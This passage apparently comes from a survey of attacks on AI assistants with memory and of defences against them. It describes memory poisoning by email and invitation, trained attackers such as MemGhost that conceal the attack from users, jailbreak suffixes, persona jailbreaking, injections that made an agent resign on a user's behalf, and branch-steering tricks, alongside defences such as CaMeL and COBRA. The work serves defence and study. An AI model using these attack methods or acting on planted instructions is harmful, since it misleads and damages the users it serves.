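Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built a similar attack called GhostWriter, which arrives in an email or a calendar invitation. In one scenario, the message claims a colleague has a new email address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, running each one with four different models. Each system started with memories from a simulated working week.

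On average, the systems saved the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time. These rates are higher than those of Dash and colleagues partly because most of these systems save something from every message without checking whether it is safe. The follow-up request was also designed to match the planted entry, so 60% is an estimate for requests the attacker had in mind, not for any request a user might make.

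An attack can also be spread over several entries or lie dormant. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name, compares three designs. In the simplest, one entry contains the whole false claim. In a combined attack, several entries look harmless separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. For the café, one entry might record that it has two approved bean suppliers, another that the newer one should get all regular orders, and a third that Northgate is the newer one. In a triggered attack, the entry affects the agent's behavior only in a particular situation, such as when it places the order before a holiday.

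To check that combined attacks really depend on the combination, Gao and colleagues removed entries and measured how much the agent's response changed. For two entries i and j, the interaction is

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij

where Δ_i is the change from removing entry i alone, Δ_j the change from removing j alone, and Δ_ij the change from removing both. Suppose the attack needs both entries and a corrected response counts as a change of 1. Removing either entry corrects the response, and so does removing both, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries contributed independently, Ω would be 0. The average for combined attacks was 0.176, so the entries did interact. When the researchers removed all the planted fragments, 88.9% of the poisoned responses became correct.

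Across ten models with no defence, simple attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases, combined attacks in 51.7% and triggered attacks in 76.7%. A combined attack also requires the agent to retrieve every fragment at the same time.

### An attacker trained on agents with memory

People designed most of these attacks by hand or found them by automated search. The clearest example of a trained attacker is MemGhost, built to write a single poisoned email (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*). It writes the email without information about which model the victim's assistant uses or what is in the assistant's memory. The attacker can't query the assistant, see what it does with the email or send a revised version.

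To train MemGhost, the researchers ran local agents with email and memory as stand-ins for the victim. They scored each attempt on whether the false content entered memory and whether the agent's reply revealed the attack. They first trained the attacker to imitate high-scoring emails, then used reinforcement learning across stand-ins with different configurations. The trained attacker writes its email in a single pass.

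The test was stricter than the training reward. An attack counted only if the agent saved the false memory, said nothing revealing to the user and behaved differently in a new session because of it. MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that none of seven other attacks was nearly as reliable, and that MemGhost remained effective against defences applied to the input, the model or the surrounding system.

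The hand-designed attacks of Dash and colleagues changed OpenClaw's response in about 5% of cases. The two studies used different models, cases and scoring, so training may not explain the whole difference. But the difference fits the results for injections and Go programs, where an agent that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against an attacker trained to attack it.

Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't inspect the memory or the agent's tool calls. This seems realistic for agents that check an inbox unattended on a schedule and report only when something needs attention.

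| Attack | How its text was produced | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | By hand | Talk to an agent whose memory others share | 62% with an empty memory, 6–7% with six correct entries (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Dash and colleagues' six classes | By hand | Place text where the agent will read it | About 5% on OpenClaw, 43% on Hermes |
| GhostWriter | By hand, with optional rewriting to improve retrieval | Send an email or invitation | About 60% |
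| Wang and colleagues' attack | Automated search for a trigger | Talk to the agent or place text where it will read it | 77–95% when the trigger appears |
| MemoryDojo | A language model revises drafts, without training | Add text to one tool result | All five memory systems susceptible |
| MemGhost | A trained attacker | Send one email | 71.4–87.5% |

The success rates aren't comparable across rows, because each study counts success differently.

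### Deciding what to save

A defence can act when the assistant saves an entry, when it retrieves one, or when it responds. The simplest option is to filter incoming text with an existing prompt-injection detector. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to look for injections. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation but only 43% of those written as ordinary information, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining or adapting three detectors for memory poisoning brought little improvement. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with their version of PromptArmor, which caught 85% of GhostWriter messages containing orders but only 6% of those containing politely worded false claims.

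An admission check asks instead whether the content belongs in memory. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on utility u, trustworthiness r, type t and origin o, and a program calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The program saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. If Northgate's email gave the assistant an order, its vulnerability would be 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program would reject it. If the email stated a preference instead, its vulnerability would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the program would save it if the model rated it useful enough. The program would also save a false fact rated useful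 enough, because a fact's vulnerability is 0 whoever sent it.

This may be why the middle level still let in at least 70% of GhostWriter's politely worded messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and a second model that looks for signs of the message having manipulated the first model. It cut admissions to an average of 15% with three of the models, but still admitted 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model.

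Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues show that such scores can fail badly. Their defence gave each candidate a trust score based partly on whether the agent's answer matched the correct answer in the dataset, which a deployed assistant wouldn't have. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 attacks. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so filtering by score later could not have separated the attacks from the good entries.

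### Screening what comes back

A check at retrieval can compare an entry with the current request and with the other entries, which an admission check can't do because the request doesn't exist yet. Gao and colleagues tested defences at both stages against their three kinds of attack. The last column gives accuracy with no poisoned entries.

| Defence | Simple attack | Combined attack | Triggered attack | Accuracy without attack |
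|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check when saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge when saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

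The consistency check stopped most simple attacks but missed a larger share of the others, because a fragment or a dormant entry can look harmless when the system saves it. Favouring reliable sources hardly affected simple attacks but cut combined attacks by two-thirds. A combined attack can fail if retrieval leaves out any one of its fragments, while a simple attack needs only one entry. The standard filter for improbable wording stopped few attacks and reduced the agent's accuracy by a third.

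Combining several defences worked best and barely affected accuracy. But the test used fixed cases, as did the original tests of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

AM-Sentry's retrieval screen removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It also removes instructions unless they come from a trusted source, an exception it needs because many genuine preferences are instructions, such as "always copy in my business partner". The screen therefore works best when the system has recorded each entry's source.

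The screen and the strictest admission level together cut the average success rate of Torres and colleagues' attack to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. In one memory system, answers matched the reference slightly less closely, with scores falling by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also has to make extra model calls when it saves and retrieves each entry. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers didn't know about the defence, and they leave adaptive attacks for future work.

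### Checking the response

The last chance to stop a poisoned memory comes when the assistant answers or acts, and defenses at this stage have the least evidence behind them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' system checks the health-record agent's code for dangerous operations and can use a language model to judge whether the code is relevant to the question. These checks could catch a memory that makes the agent delete files, but they are less likely to catch one that makes it request the wrong patient's records, because the code for that is ordinary. Their results cover what the system saved and don't show how many attacks the output check stopped by itself.

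They suggest checking the effect against a source that the memory can't alter, such as the hospital's patient database. The café owner could similarly keep a list of approved suppliers outside the assistant's memory, and a program could refuse orders to anyone else. Such a check doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. But it covers only decisions that have an outside record, and the owner has to update the list whenever she really changes supplier.

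Asking the user to confirm covers more cases but interrupts her more often. Its effectiveness also depends on what she sees. A message that the assistant is ordering from her preferred supplier encourages her to approve. If the message adds that the preference came from a stranger's email, she has a reason to object. The system can show this only if it recorded the source when it saved the entry, as Dash and colleagues recommend. The same record would help her find later entries that grew out of the false one.

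Notifying the user of every new memory would also make an attack harder to hide, if a program sends the notice and the model can't suppress it. MemGhost learned to keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack, but it had no control over messages from outside the model. If an assistant saves dozens of entries a day, users would get too many notices to read, so a developer might send them only for entries that could redirect money or messages. If the user misses the notice, the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

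## Models adapted to one person

Memory poisoning depends on planted false entries. Most of what a personal assistant stores about its user is true, but true information can also change how a model responds to a harmful request. Developers mainly personalise a model either by adding stored memories or a written profile to its context window, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or by training it further on the user's data.

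### The same requests with and without a user's history

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that built DialTree) tested the effect of ordinary, harmless memories. The researchers gave assistants the conversation histories of ten personas, covering routines, hobbies, work and plans, and then sent them 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech.

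Each assistant answered with three retrieved memories in its context window. For comparison, the same model answered the same requests under the same instructions with no information about the user. A classifier labeled an answer unsafe if the answer accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone do harm. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

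| Model | Unsafe answers without memories | Unsafe answers with memories, range over five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The paper reports relative increases from 15.8% (3.7 percentage points) to 243.7% (21.9 points). The largest was for DeepSeek, partly because it started from a low rate. Its answers to requests about self-harm changed most, from 1% unsafe without memories to 20–40% with them.

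Tests without memories can be misleading. For GPT-4o, such a test would have missed about half of the unsafe answers the model gave with memories. Some of the requests are mild, though, such as how to get someone fired, so these percentages don't show that a personalised assistant would explain how to build a weapon.

### How a true memory can excuse a request

Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation," meaning that the model infers an innocent reason for the request from the memories. In their example, the user's history mentions hiking, so the assistant treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires and answers it in detail.

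To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money troubles, to the personas' histories. Unsafe answers increased mainly where the theme matched the request, as money troubles match questions about fraud. For other categories of request, the rate stayed level or fell. They conclude that the content of the memories matters, rather than the amount. But the amount also made a difference in their results. With GPT-4o-mini and one memory system, the rate rose from 25.1% with one retrieved memory to 31.2% with ten. This may be because a larger selection is more likely to include a memory that matches the request.

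The researchers also found the direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding memories moved the activations for harmful requests along this direction, towards those for harmless requests. This fits their explanation, but adding any harmless text might have a similar effect. A comparison with irrelevant memories of the same length would help test this.

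In another test, a language model wrote 1,986 harmful requests, each tailored to a persona's life. Without memories, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 11.4% of them, about the same rate as for the ordinary requests. With the MemOS memory system, it gave unsafe answers to 29.3% of the tailored requests and 23.2% of the ordinary ones.

The rate also varied between personas. It was 40.8% for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant emotionally, and 15.9% for Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routines. Guo and colleagues suggest that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. However, the rates without memories were already 15.8% for Deborah's requests and 6.6% for Evan's, so adding memories multiplied both by about 2.5. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences between the two personas' requests.

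### A reminder before the answer

Guo and colleagues propose a two-step defence. A model first flags any retrieved memory that might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes a short reminder not to use personal information to justify an unsafe answer. The memories stay in the context window.

| Memory system, with GPT-4o-mini | Unsafe answers without the reminder | Unsafe answers with it |
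|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% |

Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that intent legitimation causes much of the problem. But with two of the systems, the reminder lowered the rate below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini had without any memories, so it must do more than cancel the memories' effect. Its instructions to refuse several broad classes of request would probably make an assistant without memories more cautious too.

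The reminder hardly affected how well MemOS and MemU answered questions about past conversations. A-Mem's score fell from 30.0 to 24.4 in one of the paper's tables and to 21.2 in another. The questions tested recall, so the scores don't show how often the reminder makes an assistant refuse a harmless request about, for example, the user's depression.

### A profile that made agents more cautious

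Personal information can also make agents less likely to carry out harmful tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested agents on 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of each task an agent completes. Some versions of the tasks began with a short profile of the user, a project coordinator who likes reading and films. With the profile, the agents generally completed less of the harmful tasks and refused more often. Adding that the user had a mental health condition often strengthened the effect, but the changes were modest and not all were statistically reliable.

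The agents also did less of the harmless work. GPT-5.2's score on harmless tasks fell from 62.3% without the profile to 55.7% with it, and to 51.9% when the profile mentioned the condition.

DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies. Personal information made it less safe in the first and more cautious in the second, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The most likely reason is that Yildirim's profile had nothing to do with the tasks, while a memory system retrieves the entries closest to the request. Yildirim's agents also used tools, whereas Guo and colleagues' assistants only answered questions. Running AgentHarm with memories that match each task would show which difference matters.

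Nor is the added caution a dependable defence. Yildirim found that a simple jailbreak could weaken or override it.

### Persona drift

A long conversation might also change a model's general manner, not just how it interprets a single request. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that a developer had assigned a personality, such as a highly agreeable tutor. The attacker can't edit the developer's instructions but can write user messages. The attack, called PHISH, fills those messages with personality questions and answers that describe the opposite character.

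The models took a personality questionnaire before and after the attack. It rated five traits, including agreeableness and extraversion, from 1 to 5. The success score is

STIR = 100 / (4·|T|) · Σ_i max(0, d_i · (P_post,i − P_pre,i))

where T is the set of traits under attack and |T| is their number. P_pre,i and P_post,i are the ratings of trait i before and after, and d_i is +1 if the attacker wants to raise the trait and −1 if the attacker wants to lower it. The 4 is the largest possible change. If an attacker tries to lower agreeableness alone and it falls from 4.5 to 1.5, the score is 100 × 3/4 = 75%.

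On one questionnaire, PHISH scored 89.9% against GPT-4o and 95.6% against DeepSeek-V3. The effect grew as the attacker added turns. But the models answered the questionnaire just after reading similar questions with answers, so they may have been continuing a pattern without changing much in other ways. In simulated tutoring, customer support and mental health conversations, the highest score was about 30%.

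Sandhan and colleagues tried three defences. Examples of the original personality slowed the change, and written warnings worked until the attacker added enough material. Rephrasing the attacker's messages gave inconsistent results.

The experiments measured how a deliberate attack shifted personality, and did not measure refusals. They don't show that months of ordinary conversation would change an assistant in the same way, or that a changed personality would make it refuse less.

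### Further training on a user's data

The evidence on how further training affects safeguards is mixed, and most of it comes from models trained on data about tasks instead of people. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which further training weakened a model's safeguards. In one, researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards by training it on 340 adversarial examples. In others, training on harmless general-purpose data partly removed safeguards, and examples containing lists or mathematics weakened them the most.

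Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found a less consistent effect in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They trained four small models on harmless data, such as mathematics problems and science questions, using LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions.

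The models generally became less safe in the first one or two passes, then recovered. By the end, the one-billion-parameter Llama model gave more harmful answers on average than it had at the start. Both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Task accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so developers would probably choose that version.

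The safety measurements can be misleading. Some models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and did the same with unsafe questions. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the conclusions depended on the set of questions and the judge used.

No model in either paper was trained on one person's messages. Personal emails differ from mathematics problems in length, tone and subject, so these results can't show whether such training would weaken refusals.

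### Do a developer's tests cover every copy?

If each user's assistant differs from the version the developer tested, the test results may not apply to it. Measurements support part of this argument, since the same model gave unsafe answers at different rates with and without memories, and small models changed during further training. The tests covered only ten personas and a few trained models, so the claim that some users of a large service have assistants far less safe than the average is an extrapolation.

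Testing with a sample of realistic histories would give a better estimate of the average but could still miss rare cases. Suppose one user in a thousand has a history that makes the assistant much less safe. A test with 300 randomly chosen histories would miss every such history about 74% of the time (0.999^300). Training the assistant further for each user makes the problem harder because each copy then has its own parameters.

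Attackers can adapt to these differences too. Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, using jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They call this personalising an attack, although they adapted it to a model, not a person.

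They began with suffixes that GCG, the gradient method, had found using full access to Vicuna. A small attacker model learned to imitate these suffixes, then was trained further by reinforcement learning against Mistral 7B, using only that model's replies. The reward was higher when a reply more closely resembled a sentence agreeing to help. On 400 requests not used in training, the success rate rose from 87% with the best original suffix to 91% with the adapted ones. The difference is 16 requests, which could be due to chance. The test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

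The original suffixes are more informative about differences between models. Suffixes that were each written for one request succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna but only 51% on Mistral. A single suffix written to work on all 100 training requests succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna and 88% on Mistral. The broad attack therefore lost much less of its effectiveness than the narrow ones when the target changed.

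Variation between copies could also help the defender, because an attack that works on one user's assistant may fail on another's. The attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed did not transfer reliably to other models, and neither did those of an early GPT-Red. Variation should hinder an attacker less if it learns each target separately, because it can look for a new attack wherever the old one fails. These are inferences from tests on different models, not on personalised copies. Assistants that differ only in their memories share the same parameters, so an attack would probably transfer between them more easily.

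An attacker that gets no feedback from its target can still practise on varied stand-ins, as MemGhost did. Reusing attacks on other models can also be worthwhile, even if most attempts fail. Replayed attacks succeeded against other models 11.8% of the time, and at that rate one message sent to 10,000 assistants would succeed against about 1,180.

### What people tell a personalised model

The more an assistant knows about its user, the more an attacker can steal from it or use to make a message convincing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personalisation makes people share more. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for a control group.

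People in all three groups disclosed more personal details from one day to the next. The number rose faster in the group with conversation summaries, which averaged 3.34 disclosures compared with 3.04 in the control group. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' ratings of how intimate the conversations were did not differ between groups, so people may, without noticing, share more with a chatbot that remembers them.

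Personalisation had mixed effects on trust. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The summaries can't have caused this, because none existed yet, but the chatbot already had instructions to personalise its replies. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group. In a separate task, the personalised groups accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the control group. The group with summaries accepted plausible ones somewhat more often, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

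After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. The survey group was more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. Personalisation therefore doesn't necessarily make people rely on a chatbot instead of other people.

Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant with memory gradually accumulates information worth stealing, though they did not test attacks. Their study covered five days of conversations on assigned topics, so it can't show how much of this information an assistant would hold after a year.

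### Imitating someone the user knows

Attackers can also personalise their own models. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) argues that imitating a particular person's writing has become cheap. The paper cites experiments in which researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 75 of one person's emails. Human evaluators judged more than half of the model's emails genuine, even after being warned to be suspicious. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200.

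Text from such copies is also harder to identify as machine-written. Training on one person's emails changes the statistical patterns in a model's text, so the text resembles neither the original model's output nor that of copies trained on other people's emails. Here the variation between copies helps the attacker. Iofinova and colleagues argue that it would make it difficult to keep a record of known machine-written text for comparison.

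One objection is that phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information or money, already works without personal imitation. Iofinova and colleagues agree that more research is needed to measure how much imitation adds. Another objection is that people could sign their messages cryptographically, which would prove who sent them. Iofinova and colleagues reply that few people do so, and that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could sign a false message.

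An attacker could use the same method to mislead an assistant. With enough emails from the café owner's business partner, the attacker could write to the owner's assistant in the partner's style and ask it to change supplier. The assistant might trust the message more if it judges senders by how they write, but imitation would not help against a program that verifies the sender's identity. This is an extrapolation, since those experiments tested the imitations on people, not assistants.

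## Protecting a deployed agent when the model can still be fooled

A program that verifies who sent an email protects the café owner even if the message would have fooled her assistant. Agents need such protections because training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI and Google have published accounts of how they combine these protections with training.

### ChatGPT Atlas and its update cycle

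OpenAI launched its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. In agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user, including on sites where the user is logged in. After the launch, several security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent (Fortune, 2025).

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post from OpenAI, explains how the company searches for such attacks itself. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections for the browser agent. Like GPT-Red, this attacker can test and revise drafts before submitting one. It tests them in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.

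The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI had not seen some of its strategies in tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply.

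When OpenAI finds a new kind of attack, it trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. It can also imitate attacks it observes in real use and put them through the same process. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

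OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, because its attacker model sees the agent's private reasoning and has more computing power. This helps only against the attacks that model finds, and trained attackers tend to settle on a few techniques. OpenAI concedes in its post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. The Decoder called the comparison misleading. One difference is that a con artist has to persuade each person separately, whereas an injection that fools one copy of a model may fool every user's copy.

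By March 2026 OpenAI was designing its agents on the assumption that some attacks would succeed. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) prints part of an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT the year before. The email read like a routine note about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says that filters rarely catch such messages, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found.

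The post compares an agent to a customer service worker. A company expects some customers to lie to its staff, so its payment system caps the refunds that any worker can give. In an agent, OpenAI looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence it, paired with a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so a control on the sink can stop it even when the model believes the attacker. Training on GPT-Red's attacks has since made models less likely to be fooled, but they still need these controls.

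### Google's adaptive tests of Gemini

Google has published the measurements that OpenAI's posts on Atlas lack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an injection could make Gemini send out a private detail, such as the user's passport number, by email or through a calendar entry. The attacker didn't know what the user and Gemini had discussed, so the same injected text had to work across many conversations.

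The researchers used three automated attacks. TAP, the tree search also used to test PIPETTE, uses only Gemini's output. In the actor-critic attack, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

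Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Injections developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded against it much more often than the replayed ones.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
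|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date", and the table supports that comparison. But one attack, TAP, still obtained the passport number 94.6% of the time. Google had trained the model on the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain TAP's high success rate on the calendar, although the other two attacks' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email.

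A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's calendar success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. The warning would also hinder users who want the assistant to share such information, for example to book a flight. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works well in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action, and would work less well against longer attacks.

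They conclude that no single layer of defense is enough, and Google's products add several. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these products notify users about injections and ask them to confirm risky actions. Google also describes separate models that detect malicious instructions.

### CaMeL and a redirected payment

Another approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and restricts what can happen next. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in two and a half years. He considered CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, an exception.

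CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter carries out the plan and, as TechSpot explains, traces where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the café owner asks her assistant to pay the latest invoice from Harrow Coffee, a supplier she has paid before. An attacker posing as Harrow has sent an invoice with a note saying that the company's bank account has changed and asking the assistant to forward the café's last bank statement. A simplified plan might be:

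```
invoice = find_email("latest invoice from Harrow Coffee")
amount  = read(invoice, "total due")
account = saved_payee("Harrow Coffee")
pay(account, amount)
```

The privileged model writes these four lines before the assistant opens any email. The second line sends the invoice to the quarantined model. Even if the invoice fools that model completely, the model can't forward the bank statement, because it has no email tool and the interpreter runs only the steps in the plan. The new account number has no effect either, since the plan takes the account from the owner's saved payees.

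Untrusted text can't add or reorder actions here, a property called control-flow integrity. That would not be enough if the owner had never paid Harrow before, because the plan might then take the account number from the invoice. The same four steps would run in the same order and send the money to the attacker.

As a second protection for such cases, CaMeL labels each value with its origin and who may see it, and the interpreter checks these labels before any sensitive action. An account number from the attacker's email keeps its label through the rest of the plan, so a rule for payments can block it or make the assistant ask the owner first. But somebody has to write that rule, and it can't reject everything that comes from an email, because the assistant also needs the amount due from the invoice to pay it. An attacker could still inflate the bill, up to whatever limit the rule sets.

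According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without it, and no injection succeeded within the threat model. The agent read and wrote almost three times as many tokens, which raises its running costs by a similar factor. The few fixed attacks that counted as successes against CaMeL in the PIPETTE experiments may have met their goals by changing a value in a permitted action.

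### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If the café owner copies a paragraph from a malicious website into her request, the privileged model treats it as her own words and may base its plan on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes addressing this limit by screening the request before CaMeL processes it.

The guarantee also covers only the assistant's actions, not the text it writes. If the owner asks for a summary of the invoice, the summary can repeat a false statement from it, and she may act on that statement herself. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm.

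They also demonstrated two working leaks through side channels, which reveal information without sending it directly. If a plan visited a web page once for every unpaid bill, whoever runs the page could learn the number of bills by counting the visits, even though no visit contains that number.

Plans are most limited when untrusted text has to decide what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. A plan can allow for that one possibility, but not for every instruction that an email from the owner's accountant might contain. When an instruction falls outside the plan, the agent has to refuse or ask the owner to approve each action.

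Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that models can still be fooled and recommend building narrower agents. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In one of their designs, a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The worst outcome is that a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a real one. Such an agent is safer because it does one job, so a user who wants a general assistant would need many of them or would have to accept more risk.

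Memory creates another problem because a poisoned value can be stored and affect a later request. *SPA* (2026) extends planning in advance to assistants that persist across requests. It keeps security labels attached to stored results and never shows the planning model what those results contain. In the café, a supplier preference that came from a stranger's email would still be labeled with that origin three weeks later.

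### Agents that work through a screen

A plan is easiest to write when each tool has a clear purpose, such as making a payment. Agents like the one in Atlas click on positions on a screen, and the same click can close a window or confirm a transfer. The planning model also can't reliably predict what the screen will show.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. At each branch, the quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter chooses among the paths already in the plan.

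Isolation sharply reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On 109 tasks that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do without isolation, the isolated version succeeded in 28% on a single attempt. The paper's headline result, that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, is based on five attempts per task. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but the isolated version had three attempts. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

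Branches also give attackers a new opening, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, because so many websites have them. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. If the quarantined model directs the click to the advertisement, the attacker's site opens even though the agent has followed its plan exactly. The researchers tried to catch such tricks by comparing the screen with the page's code and by asking a second model. Both checks could fail, and making them stricter interfered with harmless tasks.

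*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that moves the check to the point where a click has an effect. Before the agent sees any web page, COBRA limits which sites each branch may contact and, where a site's operations are known, which operations and values the branch may use. Separate programs check every outgoing web request and tool call against these limits. They would catch a click on the false cookie notice because it would send a request to a site that the branch isn't allowed to contact.

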